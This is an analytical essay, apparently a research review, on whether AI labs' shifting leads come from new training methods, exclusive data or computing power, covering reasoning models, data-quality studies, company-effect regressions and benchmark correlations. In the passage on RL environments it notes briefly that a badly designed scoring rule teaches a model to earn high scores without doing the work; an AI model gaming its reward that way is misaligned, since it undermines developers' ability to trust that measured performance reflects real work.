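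Some of the improvement came from computing power, because OpenAI let o1 think for as long as its settings allowed. But extra computing power does much less for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9% to 13%. Further training targeted at programming also helped, raising a version of o1 from the 89th to the 93rd percentile on Codeforces.

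### The faster trend since 2024

The ECI also shows a large change with reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that were the best of their kind on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The reasoning line also starts more than four points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. At the reasoning rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra in November equals about four months of progress.

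Comparing individual models built from the same data gives more direct evidence about the effect of the training method. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. According to Amodei, R1 was V3 with reinforcement learning added, so the two had the same pretraining. V3 scores 133 on the ECI and R1 scores 140. At OpenAI, GPT-4o scores about 129, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and o1 scores 143. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that GPT-4.5 is about five times as big as GPT-4o, the base model for o1. Reasoning training therefore seems to have raised the score more than a fivefold increase in size did.

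RLVR probably doesn't explain the whole change in the trend. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects everything else that developers improved in that period. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a similar acceleration in METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, starting in February or March 2024. It also points out that several non-reasoning models are on the faster trend.

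Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves by fitting them to the scores of earlier models and predicting those of later ones. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures, including the ECI. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data can't fix the date of a break very precisely. The R1 and o1 comparisons are therefore better evidence for the method than the trend is.

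### Did OpenAI really use one base model?

If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as a base, post-training achieved much more than the comparison with o1 suggests. GPT-5.2 scores 153 on the ECI, so OpenAI would have gained 24 points over GPT-4o with no new pretraining run.

OpenAI doesn't disclose which model came from which base. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, made its own guesses from the models' prices and knowledge cutoff dates. It concluded that o1 and the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 came from GPT-4o, but that the o3 released in April 2025 came from GPT-4.1. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a new base, since AI Futures Project would use that term even if OpenAI had only continued GPT-4o's pretraining on more recent text.

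Before GPT-5 came out, the group also guessed that its base would be GPT-4.5 or a new model of similar size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts against this, because the training compute of a model built on GPT-4.5 would include all of GPT-4.5's. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026) also implies that OpenAI didn't fully retrain a base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. The claim about a single base is therefore uncertain, but OpenAI probably got from o1 to GPT-5.2 without building on a larger pretrained model. Post-training includes both methods and purchased tasks, so this success isn't by itself evidence that research matters more than data.

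### Why the method spread quickly

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. If nobody had copied the techniques, that would have been a lead of 15 to 25 months, at the rates of sixfold and threefold a year. But Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that reasoning reached Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months.

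OpenAI had tried to protect the method to some extent by hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of the reasons. But the method was valuable because it improved models at little cost, which also made it cheap to copy. Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. On those figures, tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, which any rival with a good pretrained model could afford.

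Amodei described this in early 2025 as a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could produce good reasoning models because they were all still spending little on reinforcement learning. As spending rose, fewer companies would be able to keep up. A new method may therefore be easiest to copy just after its discovery, which is when the discoverer's lead should be safest according to the research explanation. Later, computing power and the supply of tasks would matter more.

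### Where answers can't be checked

The main objection to treating RLVR as a general advance is that it needs answers a computer can check. Amodei says it greatly improves performance on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" and on reasoning that resembles them. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately tried to improve.

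The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It also involves programming, but models have no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If that is the reason, the gains from RLVR may not extend to all programming tasks, let alone every field. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

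In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved slowly at using computers, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, because a model also needs to repeat the task many times under identical conditions. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand copies of the same software project, but they can't all go through the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Developers have to build replicas, which is slow. Nobody can build a good replica of a court case or an election, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

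Using one multiplier for all fields is misleading for a method like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLVR is worth a factor of 10 in mathematics, 1.5 in legal drafting and 1 in personal writing. If r is 6 and nobody copies the method, the discoverer leads by 15 months in mathematics, by less than three months in legal drafting and not at all in personal writing.

The method also increased the demand for data because, as Kourabi and Patel note, developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Once rivals had copied RLVR, differences in their tasks could make their models differ, as the data explanation predicts.

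Research can supply some of these tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a project that has a language model insert errors into working software, for example by subtly altering a function or undoing a past improvement. The project keeps an error only if it makes at least one existing test fail, so every task comes with a way to check the solution. This works because software already has tests, which legal work lacks.

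Many developers are betting that practice on enough different tasks will produce general skills, such as persisting with a long project after setbacks. Kourabi and Patel offer some support for this, reporting that OpenAI feeds data from all its programmes back into mid-training and that this improves performance in all areas. Dwarkesh Patel is more doubtful and cites a remark by Amodei that models may do worse on long inputs if they trained on short ones. If practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, practice on office tasks may not carry over to building a company either. But the remark was about length, so it provides little evidence about transfer between subjects.

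### New ideas or new datasets?

The researcher Jack Morris goes further in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, arguing that all the major breakthroughs came from new sources of data. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Transformers made it possible to train on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback used people's judgements about which answers were good, and reasoning models used automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. Morris argues that in each case the underlying methods were decades old, and what was new was using the data at large scale.

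Morris also cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the Transformer in hundreds of ways and ended up with roughly the same performance as the Transformer on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that there is a limit to what any method can learn from a given dataset. But two methods that perform equally well may share a weakness that a third would overcome.

Someone still had to discover how to use each kind of data. The web was full of text before 2017, and compilers could check programs long before 2024. Every developer had access to compilers, so that access can't explain why OpenAI released the first reasoning model. OpenAI's willingness to spend years on an unpopular idea is a much better explanation. Morris's account is more convincing about what happens next, when companies that all know the method compete to find more things to check.

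Morris thinks researchers might have managed with an older design, such as the LSTM, if nobody had invented the Transformer. But Byrnes says replacing LSTMs made a huge difference, which grows with model size. Researchers using LSTMs might eventually have got similar results from web data, but only with far more computing power.

Morris does accept that research has made models cheaper. This is a bigger concession than it seems because, according to Amodei, companies spend the savings on more capable models. A company that halves its training costs can therefore have a better model than its rivals in the same month, using the same data.

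If the next breakthrough comes from a new source of data, the first company to exploit it may not have to share the data. Morris's leading candidate is video, and people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. Google owns YouTube, so a breakthrough in learning from video could give Google a lead that rivals couldn't close just by copying the method.

### Learning from fewer examples

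A method that let models learn from far fewer examples would be a much more general advance than RLVR. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as humans in training, and says this is why they depend on tasks they can repeat thousands of times. If a developer found a way to learn from a tenth as many examples, it could use 10,000 legal tasks to match a rival that had 100,000, and the same would be true in medicine or engineering. Its lead would be broad, and its rivals' large collections of tasks would lose much of their value.

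Models already learn efficiently within a single session from the text in front of them. Some developers therefore expect longer sessions to be enough, since a model that could draw on six months of work within one session might not need further training. Patel objects that this takes too much memory. The temporary record of a session with Meta's Llama 3 70B grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, while in training the model stores about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less. The lessons from a session are also lost unless the developer can put them into the model's weights.

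Some products do update a model's weights using data from their users. Cursor's tool for predicting a programmer's next edit learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but all it learns from any of them is which suggestions people accept. A week of one employee's work provides far too little data for this kind of training.

Patel's most concrete proposal is on-policy self-distillation. A model works through a long session, learns what it needs to know about the job, and then acts as the teacher. A copy without the session's history attempts the work, and training moves the probability the copy gives each token towards the teacher's. This method needs no automatic checker and gives the copy feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. However, the teacher must have learned the right lessons, and its feedback becomes less useful once a mistake has led the copy down a path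 the teacher would never have taken.

A more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, is for the model to build its own simulation of the job and practise in it. EfficientZero already does this with games. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model that practised in a bad simulation would learn the wrong things.

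The first company to build models that learn on the job would probably see them improve in every field where people used them. If rivals copied the method as quickly as they copied reasoning, the companies would still differ in the experience their models had accumulated. A company whose models did most of the legal work would improve fastest at law, provided its customers let it learn from their files. A very general discovery could then produce the specialised leads that the data explanation predicts.

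## How much of past progress came from data, methods and compute

Some of the most important advances could count as either data or methods, so any division of past progress between the two depends on how they are defined. One example is a filter for web text. A developer rates a sample of pages for quality, trains a small classifier to predict the ratings, and runs it over billions of other pages to choose which to keep. A model trained on the chosen pages is better, even though the developer gathered only public text. This improvement comes from data if data means any finished collection that one company could hand to another, but from a method if data means information that rivals lack.

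Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written, raises the same problem. A developer might have a model turn each chapter of a textbook into a hundred exercises with solutions. The developer could sell the exercises as a collection, but a rival that knows the procedure and has enough computing power can make its own.

In an RL environment, tasks from experts may contain knowledge that nobody had written down, so they are data under either definition. The scoring rule depends more on research, because a badly designed rule teaches the model to get high scores without doing the work.

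A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs also benefits from the computing power used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Anson Ho describes in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's training gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the teacher's training.

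| Case | If data means any finished collection | If data means information rivals lack |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that a classifier has filtered | Data | Method |
| Exercises that a model has written | Data | Mostly method |
| Tasks that experts have written | Data | Data |
| Tasks that software has made from public code | Data | Method |
| Outputs of a rival's model | Data | Neither, since the rival already has the ability |

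The broad definition is easier to use in experiments, because researchers can swap one collection for another and measure the difference. The narrow definition is closer to what Depue means by a lasting advantage, because it covers data that rivals can't reproduce, such as ten years of a bank's internal records, and not a filtered web collection, which they can reproduce once they know how to make it.

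### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

The pretraining study that OODA Loop reposted used the broad definition. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it took one public model recipe and one public text collection. A recipe specifies the network's design, the learning algorithm and settings such as how fast the model learns at each point in training. The 2019 recipe came from OpenAI's GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and a trained classifier selected its pages.

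The researchers trained new models from scratch on compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text, and they tuned the learning rate, since a bad setting could make a good training recipe look poor. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because ranking them by how well they predicted text would have been unfair when each was trained on different text.

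At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave one of 3.7. The gain from data was therefore 3.24 times as large.

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

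It accounted for 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes noise as well as any interaction between recipe and text, so the researchers concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they changed recipe and text together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the gains of 12.0 from text and 3.7 from the recipe were independent, they would multiply to 44. On these figures, a developer that already had the 2025 text would gain only a factor of about 1.25 from the 2025 recipe, while one that already had the recipe would still gain about 4 from the text. Some of the shortfall may be noise, and a formula can fit 49 scores well but miss an overlap among the newest recipes and collections. Data contributes more than methods whichever is updated first, but how much more depends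 on the order.

Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They improved through better ways of extracting, filtering and choosing text, so under the narrow definition nearly all of the 12.0 counts as methods. The experiment included no commissioned expert work and no study of synthetic data. It is good evidence that the choice of text matters a great deal, but it provides little evidence about whether exclusive data matters.

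The gain from data also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes 22 sources including medical papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the tests mostly concern ordinary English prose. The order might well have been different on a coding test, as the data explanation would predict.

Scale is a more serious limitation, because 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of the roughly 10²⁶ now used in frontier training. Bad text harms a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less capacity. For a large model, strict filtering may leave so little text that it has to train on the same pages many times. Small experiments also don't measure the benefit of methods that keep an enormous training run stable or fit it into memory. Both problems probably make data look more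 important than it is at the frontier.

The experiment also covers only pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much that omits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so two base models with the same perplexity are about equally good at what pretraining teaches. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress in open models therefore seems to have come from outside pretraining.

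### Gains that grow with scale

An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which new methods were responsible.

In one study, researchers changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the learning algorithm or the way the model represents the position of a word. Most changes gave less than a twofold improvement, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older design, but the combined changes delivered only a 7.9-fold improvement.

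In a further experiment, LSTMs and Transformers were trained at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, so no single multiplier describes it.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from the "Chinchilla" correction, named after the model Google DeepMind used to show that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. These two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else adds a factor of only about 2.6.

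The correction is also hard to classify, because it is a research finding that implies developers should use more data.

These results don't settle how much data contributed, because Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in data selection out of their total. They considered the published estimates, which go up to a factor of 3, too uncertain to use. Adding the full factor of 3 would give data about 12% of the logarithmic gain when starting from an LSTM. Starting from an early Transformer, the remaining gain is about 9.5 times, and an extra factor of 3 would give data about a third. The OODA Loop study started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and on its separate figures data accounts for about two thirds.

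Some of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their different starting points. The later starting point is more relevant to the companies now at the frontier, since all of them had Transformers long before the recent changes in the lead.

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate a long way. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they used the results to estimate gains at compute budgets about five orders of magnitude larger. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more likely to be right than the figure of 352.

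Gains that grow with scale matter for leads because the same discovery can be worth more to a company with more chips. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A network design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A small company that copied the design from a large one would then gain little from it and remain behind because it had less computing power.

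### Data inside "algorithmic progress"

Forecasters often divide progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress". The second term usually means all progress that computing power doesn't explain, including gains from better data. In its review, Epoch AI therefore prefers "software progress" and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

The review collects several estimates of how quickly software progress reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. Their central values run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 20 a year, and one estimate has a range of 2 to 400. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The uncertainty is large because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. One assumption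 about how progress works may by itself have made an estimate up to nine times too high.

A rate of 10 times a year also seems high given how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. It does use a mixture of experts and newer ways of handling long text, but those changes seem too small to explain a factor of a million. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale are both important parts of the explanation.

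The case for data that Ho finds most persuasive comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same network design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, but it performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the models to two children with the same aptitude, one of whom has spent years preparing for the exam. Developers' spending on data contractors also suggests that they think data is worth improving.

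The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3's training dataset was larger as well as better, so some of the improvement came from more computing power. Distillation may also have contributed. Millidge bases the argument mainly on experience in the field and accepts that RLVR and mid-training were real advances in method, although both depend on good datasets. Test scores also exaggerate how much a model has improved at other tasks if it was trained only for the tests.

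According to Epoch AI's review, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so those kinds of data can't be the whole explanation. But models also improved considerably in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than gains that depend on ever-larger training runs.

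### Progress that every company shares

An improvement that every developer adopts, such as training on public code repositories, can't explain why one of them leads. Data could therefore account for most past progress without explaining any of the changes in the lead.

Methods can account for most of the gap between two companies even when data contributed more to the progress of both. Suppose that since 2019 the leader has gained a factor of 12 from data and 3.7 from methods, while a follower with the same chips has gained 10 and 2. The leader is then ahead by a factor of only 1.2 in data but 1.85 in methods, so methods account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

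Most estimates of software progress can't detect such differences between companies. Ho acknowledges that one of his earlier models used the implicit assumption that every company has equally good software at any given time, which he calls clearly false. That assumption also rules out any lead from data or methods.

### How developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop that assumption. This is the analysis of 809 models behind the MIT figures for scale. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the analysis compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its formula is

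ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the model's score, y, converted to log-odds so that it doesn't flatten out near 0 or 100%. The rest divides the score into four parts:

- **Computing power, β log(c):** the effect of the operations used in training, c.
- **Shared progress, δ:** whatever improved models from all developers between one period and the next.
- **The company effect, ν:** how much better a developer's models are than their date and computing power would predict.
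- **The model effect, ε:** everything else about the individual model.

A tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Across all 809 models, computing power explains 32% of the differences in scores, the company effect 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. In samples restricted to major developers, the company effect explains up to 34%.

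Mertens and colleagues got the figure for the frontier by applying the formula to the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Computing power accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The increase in computing power alone was enough to explain the whole improvement between them. But this compares a leading model with one from two years earlier, so it doesn't measure GPT-4.5's lead over the best rival model at the time.

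Software mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50, with shared progress and company advantages contributing about equally. Overall, shared progress accounted for a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, which is less than the difference between companies. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power and Microsoft 60.5 times as much.

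Microsoft's figure shows why the company effect is of little use for separating the contributions of data and research. Mertens and colleagues include high-quality datasets and teacher models in it, along with engineering skill and tuning methods. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which Ho's review cites as an example of what synthetic data can do. Much of the factor of 60.5 may therefore reflect Microsoft's training text. Some of it may also be due to the larger models that helped write that text, whose own training compute isn't counted in Phi's total.

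The measure of computing power contains data as well. For each model, Mertens and colleagues calculate

c = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A company that licenses a trillion more tokens and trains on them appears in the results as having used more computing power. The 32% and the 88% therefore include the value of more text, as long as it is no better than the text other companies use.

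A bigger problem for explaining lead changes is that the formula gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. That effect captures a constant advantage, such as always being 3 times as efficient as rivals. But if a company finds a method that puts it ahead for four months, or buys a dataset that others match by the following spring, most of that advantage goes into the model effect. Both explanations of lead changes concern temporary advantages, so the cause may be in the 47% that the formula leaves unexplained. After adjusting for developer, date and computing power, a model at the 90th percentile among major developers was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

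When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems, this spread rose to 186 times, and company advantages played a somewhat larger part. They suggest that some developers deliberately focused on mathematics. That fits the data explanation, although methods aimed at mathematics would produce the same pattern.

### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer gives almost the opposite account of the frontier, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. A comment in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*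 (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Since the claim covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's very largest may have used more.

Outside estimates have already begun to fall. In the same thread, a forecaster cut their estimate for training the Claude Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000.

Kaplan knows how much computing power Anthropic used, while outsiders have to guess. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Anthropic was also asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Evidence that powerful models need less computing power supports that position.

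In an analysis like the one by Mertens and colleagues, the shares don't change if every outside estimate of computing power is too high by the same factor. If only the estimates for Anthropic are too high, Anthropic looks less efficient than it is. For example, if a Claude model used 10²⁶ operations but the dataset has 3 × 10²⁶, the formula will understate that model's efficiency by a factor of 3 and attribute the difference to computing power. Random errors weaken the apparent link between computing power and scores, so too little is attributed to computing power.

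The frontier result is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Mertens and colleagues report that computing power at the frontier rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, which from that starting point would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate elsewhere that pretraining cost around $200 million. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $200 million buys only about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thirtieth as many.

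This check is rough, but an error of that size would matter. At the formula's slope, a 30-fold difference in compute changes the log-odds by about 1.2, out of the 2.9 that a 5,000-fold increase provides. Computing power would still be important but would no longer explain the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The model may really have been inefficient, but overestimating its training compute would also make it look inefficient.

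The two accounts also cover different periods. The sample of 809 models ends in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, while Kaplan's figure for training compute is for models from 2026. Computing power may have been the main source of progress in the earlier period and mattered less afterwards.

Whether Kaplan's claim favours the research explanation depends on what "algorithmic" covers. The term usually includes better text and better practice tasks, in which case the claim is only that something other than computing power was responsible. If the term excludes data, the claim would strongly support the research explanation. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said which algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one contributed. Kaplan's main example of a gain that pretraining measures miss is reinforcement learning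 (RL). Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, so data must be at least part of that example.

### What the loss curves add

Kaplan's essay answers Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's pretraining results and proposed using them to set shared limits on AI development. Both companies have now released the loss of their base models, a measure closely related to perplexity, in which lower is better. 机器之心 reports the figures alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

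| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 141 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses aren't comparable, because each company measured loss on its own text. But within each company, models improved greatly with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 11 points higher than 3.5 Sonnet, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. These gains came after pretraining, where developers were adding new methods, new tasks and more computing power together, so an experiment that varies only pretraining text and model recipes can't explain them.

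Pretraining improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.279 by June 2024, and stayed there until at least February 2025. It was 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. At OpenAI, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

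OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more code could lower it without any general advance in method. Larger models or better learning algorithms could also lower it, so a drop in loss alone doesn't show what caused it. But both companies sped up at roughly the same time, which suggests that they shared at least some of the cause. If so, that shared cause improved both companies' models and did little to widen the gap between them.

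### Computing power as a cause of leads

Computing power can create a lead only if companies have different amounts of it or use it differently. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

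This difference could help explain a gradual improvement in Anthropic's position. Growing at 4 times a year instead of 3 gives a company a relative gain of about a third each year. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, that gain equals about two months of progress. But it always goes to the same company, so it can't explain why first place moves back and forth. A company can also concentrate its chips on one training run while its rival uses its own to serve customers, and annual spending figures don't show this. These differences in timing could easily account for some lead changes.

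Computing power also affects leads through research. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

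Researchers need both ideas and the chips to test them. In this model, doubling research compute with the same staff makes software progress about 37% faster. METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to provide as AI made its researchers more productive.

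The exponents are assumptions, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A company with more chips can test more methods and generate more practice tasks, then train a leading model on a fairly modest budget. Giving those methods and tasks to a rival might close the gap completely for that model, but the gap could soon reopen because the rival would still run fewer experiments.

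## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

According to the data explanation, a company that buys programming tasks should lead only in programming. But if training on them also makes the model better at mathematics, science and office work, the purchase produces an overall lead, which outsiders could easily mistake for the result of a research advance.

Benchmark statistics cover frontier models but can't show what caused a model's scores. Training experiments can show this, but the published ones use much smaller models.

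### How closely test results agree

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect opposition). A rank correlation uses only their order, so it equals 1 if models rank in the same order on coding and mathematics.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test. One might expect a much larger drop if mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities. But the comparison included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

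In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of all the test scores on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If all the tests measured exactly the same thing, the first component would account for all the variance (the spread in the scores). With 40 unrelated tests, each component would account for only about a fortieth of it.

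Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Every benchmark has a positive weight in this component and the weights are fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of all the benchmark scores. For example, the weight is 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat more orderly than it is.

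The second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is much weaker than the first and only just larger than one would expect from random data. It gives positive weights to tests in which agents carry out long tasks with tools, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

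### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain the large general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

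Gains in AI have sometimes stayed within one domain and sometimes carried over to others. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but couldn't do anything else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A simplified example shows how the contingent world can produce high correlations. Suppose that mathematics and coding are completely separate abilities, and that developers spend enough on both to raise each score by 10 points a year. Individual models land about 5 points above or below the trend, independently in each subject. The correlation between the two scores is then

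r = T / (T + S)

T is the variance due to differences in models' release dates, and S is the variance from everything else, here 5² = 25. If the models are spread evenly over five yearly releases, T is 200 and the correlation is 0.89. Over two successive years, T is 25 and the correlation is 0.5, and among models from a single year the correlation is zero.

This is a serious problem for real data. METR's measure of task length, one of the tests in Epoch AI's comparison, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

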